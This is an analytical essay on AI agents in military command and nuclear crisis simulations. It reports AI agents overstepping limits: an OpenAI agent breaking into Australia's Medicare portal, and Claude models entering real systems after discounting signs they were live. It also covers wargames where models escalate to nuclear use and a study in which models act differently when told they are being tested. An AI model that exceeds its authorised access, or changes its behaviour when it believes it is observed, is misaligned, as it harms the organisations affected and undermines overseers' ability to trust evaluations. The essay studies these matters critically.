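Davidovic imagines a commander who suspects that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an AI agent in ordinary language to work out which one. The agent might notice that three cameras picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes, and name the most likely truck. Older software could not have acted on that order, because someone had to program its goals beforehand.

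Davidovic argues that four features make agents good at such work, and that each reduces the commander's control. One is *initiative*. The agent decides whether the blue patches are enough or whether to send another sensor, and when to ask a person. Engineers can write a rule about when it must ask, but a language model will then interpret the rule. Another is *interpretation*. If radar shows a truck moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera shows one moving at 38, the agent has to work out whether they are the same truck.

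In *goal pursuit*, the agent breaks the order into smaller tasks and reorders them as conditions change, so it keeps restating what the commander wanted. Finally, its *memory* changes the standards it applies. If its memory includes a case where tree shade altered a vehicle's colour, it may accept a weaker match today. An observer would find it hard to tell whether the agent had information she lacked or had made a mistake.

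Davidovic says that agents with these features displace "normative and epistemic authority", meaning the right and power to make serious moral choices and to form the beliefs behind them. She proposes a modest minimum requirement that human judgment be part of how an ordinary person would explain why a strike hit one target and not another. If an agent gathered the evidence, weighed it and decided what to leave out, the explanation will mostly be about the agent.

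One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercised their judgment earlier, when they designed and tested the agent. She agrees that people need not decide at every stage, but thinks that an agent that reorders its tasks and changes with its memory can end up so far from anyone's intentions that those intentions no longer explain what it did. She calls the question of how far is too far one of the most important in the debate, and she doesn't settle it.

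Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the agent handles too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow. The supervisor would need a second AI system to watch the agent, and would then be judging whether the systems were working properly rather than whether there was a hostage in the truck.

The remaining objection is that a person still approves the strike. Davidovic replies with the example of a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that a man resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. She charges the suspect, who is innocent. The officer's omission explains most of why he was charged, and the prosecutor's signature on the papers explains very little.

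The story is persuasive about explanation, and it gives us good reason not to take much comfort from a signature. Blame works differently, because we blame the officer for knowing about the video and failing to hand it over. An agent that dropped the same video might have scored it as irrelevant, and there would be nobody in the officer's place to blame. Davidovic thinks agents make responsibility harder, perhaps impossible, to assign. That is a version of the responsibility gap, not an argument that the agent is responsible.

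One could also object that commanders have always reasoned from evidence that other people selected. Davidovic's position can accommodate this, because human judgment still explained the result when people selected the evidence. But her argument then depends on agents replacing analysts. An agent would be much less of a problem if it worked beside analysts who checked what it discarded.

Her conclusion is narrower than her title suggests. It covers agents used for data fusion and battle management where lives are at stake, under current and foreseeable conditions, and she allows that other agents may be compatible with human control. She considers a ban unrealistic. Among other measures, she wants limits on agents that are enforced by ordinary code and not interpreted by a language model. These would remove some of the agents' initiative, since an agent can't get around such limits as easily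 as it can reinterpret an instruction.

The argument is weaker in one way for a decision to go to war, because leaders usually have more time and more sources than a commander tracking trucks. But initiative also brings a danger that Davidovic doesn't discuss. An agent told to find out whether an adversary is preparing to attack might send a drone closer to the border to be surer of its answer, and the adversary would see the drone. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 on a routine air-sampling flight strayed over Soviet territory because its pilot got lost. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that such a plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber. Nobody in Washington had chosen to send that signal. A government that lets agents direct its sensors in a crisis gives them some ability to send such signals, even if they control no weapons.

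### What agents did in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information.

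By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded an AI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare system, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed the public tip address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the email the next day, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the breach might have affected three other government systems, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The agent's actions had led a head of government to respond publicly, though no one had intended this.

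In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned about an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability in which a combination of models got into Hugging Face, a real platform that AI researchers use to share their work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly left them connected. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

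The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

OpenAI described its models as the actors in the Australian breach, saying that "our models took actions we did not intend". ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the agent in a similar way. Marles compared the data to something behind a fence that was not particularly high, and said the agent "scaled the fence" and "It wasn't asked to." But Albanese complained to Altman, and announced that an inquiry would look at whether OpenAI could face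 criminal charges, while nobody suggested charging the agent.

The same division appears in the other cases. In *'Literally terrifying'*, a report by the Australian broadcaster SBS, OpenAI says that its models were "responsible" for the attack on Hugging Face, though the company had to explain itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to its own failure of operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, or reasoning bent towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September with six reports of worrying behaviour, also attributes the fault to the model and gives the company the duty to investigate and disclose it.

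People readily attributed the act to the machine but looked to the company for an answer, much as they say a dog bit the postman but hold its owner responsible. This fits the difference between a goal-directed actor and a moral one. The incidents are good evidence that some agents are goal-directed. The agent in the Medicare case met an obstacle, tried elsewhere and got what it was after, which is hard to describe without mentioning a goal. But it had been told to find that information about medical spending. It departed from the means OpenAI intended in order to serve an aim that someone had given it. That is a long way from having purposes of its own, and further still from weighing reasons, since motivated reasoning is close to the opposite of weighing them.

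These cases do not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour, so a defence ministry cannot use them to estimate how often an agent would exceed its orders while planning a campaign. The figure of nine runs out of 43, about one in five, comes from a hacking test with the usual safeguards turned off and internet access turned on. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as its original four, but most of those runs gave the model little chance to get out. Experiments in which models play national leaders are closer to the decisions at issue here, though they are only simulations.

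For governments, the more worrying part of the Australian case may be how long nobody in Canberra knew about it. Albanese at first dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do. If his security agencies had detected the intrusion in June, they would have seen someone taking government data and had to guess who and why. They would not naturally have guessed that it was an unsupervised research agent. In this case the target was health statistics and the company was from an allied country. If the same thing had happened to a rival's air defence network during a crisis, the rival would probably have assumed a government was behind it.

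### Commanding AI as a subordinate

If AI agents pursue goals but can't answer for what they do, an armed force could treat them as it treats junior staff. It would give them limited authority, check their qualifications, supervise them, and hold their commander responsible. Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues for this delegation model in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026). Nichols objects to the word "use" because it is a verb for tools, and thinks officers should command agents instead.

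His evidence comes from several years of running dozens of agents in his basement to hunt for underpriced computer hardware. He admits that lessons from this hobby don't carry over to combat. When his agents fail, he loses his own money, and nobody audits him. His proposals are more useful than this might suggest. He would certify an agent for particular tasks based on its record, and define beforehand when it must abort and which risks it may take. About six officers would each lead a small unit for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer, and agents would fill the remaining roles. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. Each would keep its orders, the exact version of each model, the tasks that agents gave one another and every human intervention.

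Nichols thinks something that can break a rule is no longer just a tool. He points out that a June 2026 presidential memorandum called for autonomous systems to "respect the chain of command", and argues that respect requires the discretion to do otherwise. That reads too much into the phrase, since a lift that won't move when overloaded respects its weight limit but has no choice. Still, his model doesn't need the argument, because although the Army calls its mine-detecting dogs tools, as he notes, it gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

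The comparison with a staff officer fails because an agent can't be punished. A colonel who receives authority from a general becomes answerable for how she uses it, and Nichols accepts that an agent can't be answerable in this way. The commander can take an agent off a mission, but it has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind, so the commander also bears the responsibility that would have been the colonel's. The delegation model therefore assigns responsibility as the tool view does, which makes it stricter on people than its language of subordinates suggests.

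AI agents are also harder to vet than people. An officer who has planned a division's supplies can be trusted to add up a column of figures, because human abilities tend to come together. Nichols reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in six attempts out of six, then failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older could do. Such a record is a weaker guide to performance on the next assignment than an officer's record would be. In the incidents in Anthropic's tests, the models went wrong in real systems after being told that they were in an exercise. A commander who vets agents in exercises would therefore want to know whether they behave the same way when they think a situation is real as when they think it is an exercise.

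Copies of an agent can also fail together. Suppose each of three officers has a 10% chance of missing a warning sign. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Three copies of one model with the same 10% miss rate, reading the same reports, may all miss it nearly one time in ten. Staffs rely on having several people look at the same thing, and three copies can appear to provide that without much of the benefit. Real officers aren't fully independent either, since they went to the same schools and read the same intelligence.

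An officer also serves one state, but Nichols observes that an agent running on a supplier's computers answers to both the supplier and the unit, and only one of them can be the commander. He proposes that units control their own models, which addresses the concern about decision sovereignty for a single headquarters. It also leaves much of the checking to the people who most want the agents to be ready.

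Other writers doubt that agents belong in the chain of command at all. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, calls the commercial practice of letting autonomous agents drive the work "fundamentally inappropriate" for military command. The main risk it identifies is that systems built for speed will react to an adversary's systems, which react in turn, until the exchange escalates beyond anyone's control. Nichols's commander would have little control over such an exchange, however well she had vetted her agents. His rule that agents stay away from physical force reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because he wants to start with cyber operations, which also move fast.

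AI systems might also delegate work to people. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, discuss "minotaur" teams, in which people work under the supervision or command of an AI system. The name plays on "centaur", a popular term for a human-machine team led by the human. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, speculate that commanders may become the agents of advanced AI. There is no sign of this at the strategic level, but it is easy to imagine a milder version in which a planning system assigns daily tasks to a hundred staff officers and a general reviews the plan once a week.

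### Deciding together

The delegation model still assumes that one can separate the commander's part from the agent's. Supporters of shared agency, also called distributed agency, doubt this. Scholars of military AI who take this approach include Ingvild Bode, Anna Nadibaidze and Raluca Csernatoni. The approach focuses on how people and AI interact, including how a screen presents a recommendation, how much time an operator has and what her superiors expect of her. Bode doesn't mean to excuse the humans, and has proposed practices to strengthen their role in decisions.

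C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College gives the most detailed version of this argument for commanders in *Fighting with Data* (2026). He argues that AI both speeds up military decisions and spreads the thinking over a network of people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. In his opening example, sensors detect armoured vehicles in a valley, too widely spaced for defence and too irregular for attack. A model flags the pattern as odd. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences, and they adjust the model to look for radio signals or supply trucks that would fit either explanation. The model compares the pattern with earlier reports and revises its analysis as more evidence comes in. By the end, nobody could say whether the soldiers or the model had worked out what the enemy was doing.

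This account explains some things that one would miss by examining the people and the software separately. Suppose that soldiers ask the model for signs of a feint, and it checks 60 harmless signals, each with a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident. It will find three suspicious signals on average, and at least one about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95. The soldiers asked a sensible question and the model answered it correctly, but if they don't know how many signals it checked, they will be more confident of a feint than they should be. Testing the model would reveal nothing wrong with it, and interviewing the soldiers might not reveal a problem either, because the error came from the way the soldiers and the model worked together.

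Pfaff therefore wants armies to judge the whole arrangement by how well it fits its surroundings. He proposes measuring whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, whether it helps people form plausible explanations, and whether their decisions improve with feedback. He thinks a model's record of accuracy isn't enough, because the best available plan may still fail, and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a shorter statement of the idea, draws its emphasis on adapting to an enemy from John Boyd, the strategist behind the decision loop. Judging fit works best where feedback is plentiful, as in targeting. A government decides on war perhaps once in a decade, with different people and software each time, so it would learn very little about fit from its own experience. It could measure fit in exercises, if they resembled real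 decisions about war.

Pfaff treats thinking as shared between people and AI but leaves responsibility with people. In his account, commanders and staffs still make judgments, take risks and choose what to do, while AI affects what they notice and what seems plausible to them. There is a precedent in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), where the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a US Navy ship found its position near land. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down and another plotted them on a chart, so no one person did the whole calculation. The sailors literally shared the thinking, but the captain was still answerable for where the ship went.

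Peter Layton goes further in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. He calls teams of people and machines "truly new actors" because they wage war with a collective intelligence that differs from that of humans alone. His view is attractive partly because it makes a prediction. Machines deal better with quantities than with an enemy's will, so he expects such teams to drift towards attrition, which can be counted, and away from manoeuvre, which depends on surprise and shock. He suggests that Ukraine's Delta system may have contributed to the static fighting of 2023, though he concedes that nobody could prove it. Minefields, drones and shell shortages seem enough to explain why the fighting was static. The prediction may also be out of date, since language models work with far more than numbers.

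Layton's other example is Lavender, a system that Israel used to identify suspected members of Hamas in Gaza. Officers often approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds, and foot soldiers came to dominate the lists because they were the easiest to find. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its offensive, or about 430 a day. If each had needed such an approval, a day's targets would have taken under two and a half hours of officers' time at 20 seconds each, and about 71 hours at ten minutes each. Layton has a good case that the software and its users together produced a way of fighting that neither would have produced alone, and this shared account explains the pace of the campaign. Even on this account, commanders could have slowed the campaign by requiring ten minutes for each approval and accepting fewer attacks.

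It is also doubtful that the human-AI team is a *new* actor. An army already counted as an actor by Erskine's criteria for institutions. Giving it Lavender or Delta changes how it reaches decisions, as radio and the general staff did, so it seems more accurate to describe the army as an old actor with a new way of deciding. This description also has the advantage that an army can be held responsible, unlike a pairing of an officer with a program.

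The Medicare breach is a fair test of whether shared agency explains more or only spreads blame. OpenAI's staff ran an agent without the usual safeguards and let it reach the internet. The agent found a way into data that Services Australia had protected poorly, and Australia's security agencies didn't notice the intrusion. A full explanation needs all of this, and an account that mentioned only OpenAI or only the agent would do little to prevent another breach. Naming more contributors doesn't have to reduce anyone's responsibility, although it could let each of them claim a smaller share of the blame, as Barnett complained. A burglar is no less guilty because the window was open, and whoever left it open may also be at fault. If a government went to war based on a bad assessment that its analysts and a model had produced together, the minister who chose the model, the official who ignored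 its faults and the leader who gave the order could each be fully responsible for what they did.

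## How AI models behave when they play national leaders

Researchers can test whether an AI system pursues goals in strategy by briefing a language model on a crisis, telling it that it is a president or a premier, and recording what it does. This research began in 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. The 2026 experiments use newer models and are much larger or more detailed.

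### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. He published the results in February as *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the two imaginary states resembled the United States around 1960, with better technology and more warheads, and the other resembled the Soviet Union, with a far larger army.

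On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly signalled its intentions, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. These ranged from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Any action on the nuclear part of the ladder, even a warning, carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that moved the action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

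Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The ranking of the models depended heavily on the type of game. In the table, wins exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself, but the nuclear columns include them.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | All wins | Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
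|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 67% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 50% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 33% | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 signalled restraint, acted with restraint and lost when games had no deadline, but when there was a deadline, it waited and then escalated sharply near the end. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11, with 5 needed for outright victory. Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

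If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against rivals, the chance of none falling in the four games without a deadline would be

C(8,6) / C(12,6) = 28 / 924 ≈ 3%

so luck is an unlikely explanation, though anyone who looks for patterns in 21 games will find a few this improbable. It is less certain that the deadline caused the reversal. The deadline games also told more frightening stories. In one, the enemy might launch a nuclear strike within hours, and in another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios.

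### Nuclear use and the missing concessions

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports two separate results of 95%. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95% of games. At least one side also reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in 95% of games. The second figure may slightly overstate actual nuclear use, because two of the higher levels are threats to destroy cities, not attacks.

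All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, a final warning in one game and several battlefield strikes in another, but the accident rule turned them into attacks on cities. Nuclear moves seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at the level of a limited strike or above.

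No model ever chose any of the eight options that gave something up, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of choices. Models did reduce the violence from one turn to the next, but they made no concessions even when they were losing. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) calls this perhaps the most alarming result.

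The game's rules explain some of the models' behavior. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The scoring also gave threats against cities less weight until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so first use had value beyond the damage it did. The models saw only verbal descriptions of their options and would have had to infer these rules from the results, but their briefings also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that others would see "inaction or backing down" as weakness, and another described success as requiring "decisive nuclear action".

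The scoring also made last-minute gambles sensible. Suppose that winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If nuclear war is no worse than losing, a player who faces certain defeat should take any gamble that has some chance of success. If nuclear war is instead worth −100, a gamble that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in nuclear war is worth taking only if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−100) > 0

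so p must be above 99%. Most human leaders would presumably put the cost of nuclear war at least that high. In the deadline games, territory alone decided who won when time ran out. Nuclear exchanges destroyed forces on both sides, but the game did not count the dead.

All three models played under the same rules, so the differences in their behavior must come from the models themselves. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in a scenario testing alliance leadership, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, their game lasted 16 turns and escalated to threats against cities.

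The companies have since replaced all three models. *AI #195*, a newsletter on AI (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's newest model was Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's was GPT-6.2 Astra. Payne wrote in February that some follow-up work was under way and that researchers should check whether the patterns persist in later models. No repeat of the tournament with newer models appears to be public, so the win rates describe only the three models as they were tested.

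### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models with separate multiple-choice questions instead of a long chain of moves. Two specialists in security studies wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers varied which country was making the decision. In some versions of the escalation scenarios, they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. This produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

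In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never made one. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

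These results look far milder than Payne's, but part of the contrast comes from counting answers in one case and games in the other. Payne's average game had about 16 turns and two players, so about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47

or nearly half. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per choice. The rest of the contrast probably comes from the tests themselves, since GPT-5.2 took part in both. The benchmark's questions have no opponent who moves next, no score and no previous turns to avenge.

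Repeating the prompts revealed inconsistency that a tournament could easily miss. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked such a question only once would not learn that the model might answer differently the next time. Some variation was to be expected because Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets a model choose partly by chance among likely answers, but chatbots commonly run with some randomness too. Consistency also did not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, and it chose both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model.

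The country that models advised affected their answers more than the added alarming sentences did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The alarming sentences raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. Some of the variation between countries may be sound strategy, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers on behalf of China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

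A model that is forceful on one subject may not be on another. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms control about 70% of the time, yet every model advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99% of answers. The arms-control figure also depends on which answers the models can choose from. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. No human experts answered the questions, so readers can use the benchmark to compare models with one another, but not to judge whether any of them is more warlike than the people it might advise.

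### Models and students in the same roles

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (March 2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues compare six AI models with graduate students at American universities. The students had already played four simulations, about the Middle East, US-Chinese rivalry over Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. All the simulations except the wildfire had a second round. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and menus.

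In the first round, the models' choices matched the students' between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, the range fell to 16–33%. Picking at random from three to six options would produce a match 17–33% of the time, so by then the models were doing little better than chance. Agreement was highest on the wildfire, where everyone had reason to cooperate, and lowest on the Arctic.

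Solopova and colleagues conclude that models resemble people at first and diverge as a crisis develops. That may be right, but the comparison seems to rest on one group of students for each role. A second group might have disagreed with the first as much as the models did. Without a measure of agreement between human groups, readers cannot tell whether the models diverged from people in general or only from these students. Students also have less experience than ministers and nothing to lose.

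The researchers also graded every action on a six-level scale of severity, a measure that doesn't depend on exact matches. All the models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated too, but the increase was steepest for Gemini, Claude and Mistral. Yet the models' written explanations focused mostly on stability, coordination and reducing risk. A minister who judged a recommendation by its tone could easily underestimate the severity of the recommended action.

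### Mentioning a test

All of these experiments assume that a model's behaviour under test is a guide to its behaviour in use. In September, Chupilkin (2026) checked this assumption in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* by adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to a prompt. Twenty models, including several newer than Payne's, rated from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war to change another government's policy. The probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost were each either low or high, which gave 32 possible wars. Each model rated every war ten times with the added sentence and ten times without it, for 12,800 ratings in all.

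Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. Civilian victims moved to the top for many models because the probability of success and public support lost weight, while the weight of civilian victims, relative to each model's spread of ratings, hardly changed on average.

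Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were faking. The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so a model might have read it as an instruction about which considerations to use. Either way, a defence ministry that relied on a clearly labelled safety test could underestimate how readily its model would recommend force in ordinary use. Games might lead it to overestimate this, if a model takes the briefing as an invitation to win. The obvious precaution is to run each test both with and without any sign that it is a test.

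### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute escalation to the training text. Strategists have written much more about coercion, deterrence and the uses of nuclear threats than about how leaders de-escalate, so models learn less about de-escalation.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspected that the games themselves were causing AI players to escalate. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely rather than choosing from a list. In the first version, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, expecting escalation, but the players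 again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and Red and Blue fought a nuclear war.

The result suggests that an explicit objective caused the escalation, but League and Dawson do not claim to have shown this. They ran each version only a few times. Payne's game also differed from theirs in at least two ways, with a built-in contest for territory and a fixed menu of options, and they cannot tell which difference mattered. They conclude that nobody yet knows where escalation comes from and want wargamers to run controlled experiments that would settle the question.

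The other studies suggest that there is more than one cause. The eight models in the nuclear benchmark answered identical questions but differed almost threefold in how often they chose a nuclear option. This must be due to differences between the models, most likely in how their developers trained them. Wording matters too, as the North Korean and American results show. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. On game design, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that changing the conditions of a simple security game had similar main effects across different models.

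It is still unknown how much each cause contributes to a result like Payne's. A fairly simple experiment could separate the effects of the two differences League and Dawson identify. Researchers would run the same crisis in four versions, with or without an explicit objective and with either a menu of actions or free moves. If objectives drive escalation, nuclear use should be more common in the versions with an objective, whatever the format. If the menu drives it, perhaps because seeing "limited nuclear use" on a list makes it look like an ordinary choice, nuclear use should depend more on the format. Repeating the experiment with several models would show how much the results depend on training.

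When players can make free moves, someone has to decide what happens after a player announces, say, a partial blockade. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model acts as referee, its wording determines the simulated reality, and it can escalate a crisis that the players were trying to calm. Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in AI systems that influence decisions, and would keep the games out of planning and policy until someone has made an auditable case that they are safe to rely on.

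The design of a simulation affects how its wars unfold. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI-generated scenarios in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining. In Payne's tournament, whose rules awarded victory based on territory, every contest between rival models had a winner.

### Playing a part and having a goal

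Consistent strategic behavior would be evidence that a model is an actor in the sense of pursuing goals. Claude's play in the tournament is the best candidate for such evidence. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its public signals 84% of the time. At the middle levels, its actions were more escalatory than its signals 70% of the time, so opponents that had learned to trust it were unprepared. Claude threatened cities in 64% of its games but never attacked them. After a few games, an observer who assumed that its goal was to win without destroying cities could have predicted much of its play in the remaining games.

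GPT-5.2 is a harder case. Its behavior could be explained by a single aim, to avoid nuclear escalation unless defeat was otherwise certain. But some aim can always be found to fit past behavior, and this one would be more convincing if it predicted the results of new games. The benchmark also gives reason to doubt that models have settled aims. On 11% of the escalation prompts, models chose to do nothing in some of the five runs and to threaten a nuclear strike in others. A person with settled aims may waver between options that seem about equally good, but probably not between two so different.

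Role-play may also explain the consistency. Payne's briefing described the leader of State Beta as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with an "intuitive" style and "bravado". Playing that leader, Gemini wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado" while calculating coldly underneath. Payne compares this to President Nixon's "madman theory", the idea of frightening opponents by seeming irrational, but the image came from the model's briefing. Payne responds that each model played both leaders and kept its own habits in both roles. That is good evidence of real differences between the models, but those differences could lie in how the models play a role, which would not show that they share the leaders' aims.

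The distinction between a model's own goals and those of its assigned role matters less once the model is put to work. If a ministry gave an AI agent a role and an objective, and the agent pursued them through real systems, officials could best predict its behaviour by treating the objective as its goal. Games in which models play national leaders are therefore weak evidence of the goals a model would have without an assigned role. They are somewhat better evidence of what it might do in a similar role, provided that the briefing, scoring and deadline resemble the real ones.

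None of this supports calling the models moral agents. GPT-5.2 looks most like one because it described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and avoided population centres, but it may have learned to write like this without weighing any reasons. Such restraint proves little, because in Chupilkin's experiment one sentence about a test changed which consideration counted most for nine models, while every fact about the war stayed the same. That does not rule out moral agency, since people who behave better under observation are still responsible for what they do. A model would be a better candidate if it refused to order a strike, gave its reason, and kept to it when researchers changed the wording, the language and the mention of a test. In the nuclear benchmark, models hardly ever refused to answer.

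## How human judgment changes when AI gives the advice

A model that recommends a nuclear threat does harm only if somebody acts on the recommendation. Psychologists have studied since the 1990s how people treat advice from machines, at first mostly with airline pilots. They have found that people sometimes miss a machine's errors (*automation bias*) and sometimes reject its output even when it is more reliable than their own judgment (*algorithm aversion*). AI can also distort judgment by setting the starting point for people's thinking or by agreeing with whoever asks, and over the years it may deprive people of the practice they need for good judgment.

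### Following the machine

Automation bias leads people to make errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong guidance, sometimes with contrary evidence in front of them. Checking takes effort, and when a system is nearly always right, that effort nearly always seems wasted. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make its users worse at catching the errors that remain.

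Giving way to a machine isn't a bias in itself, though. Suppose an officer who labels aircraft as friendly or hostile is right 77% of the time and a program is right 95% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

program right, officer wrong: 0.95 × 0.23 ≈ 0.22

program wrong, officer right: 0.05 × 0.77 ≈ 0.04

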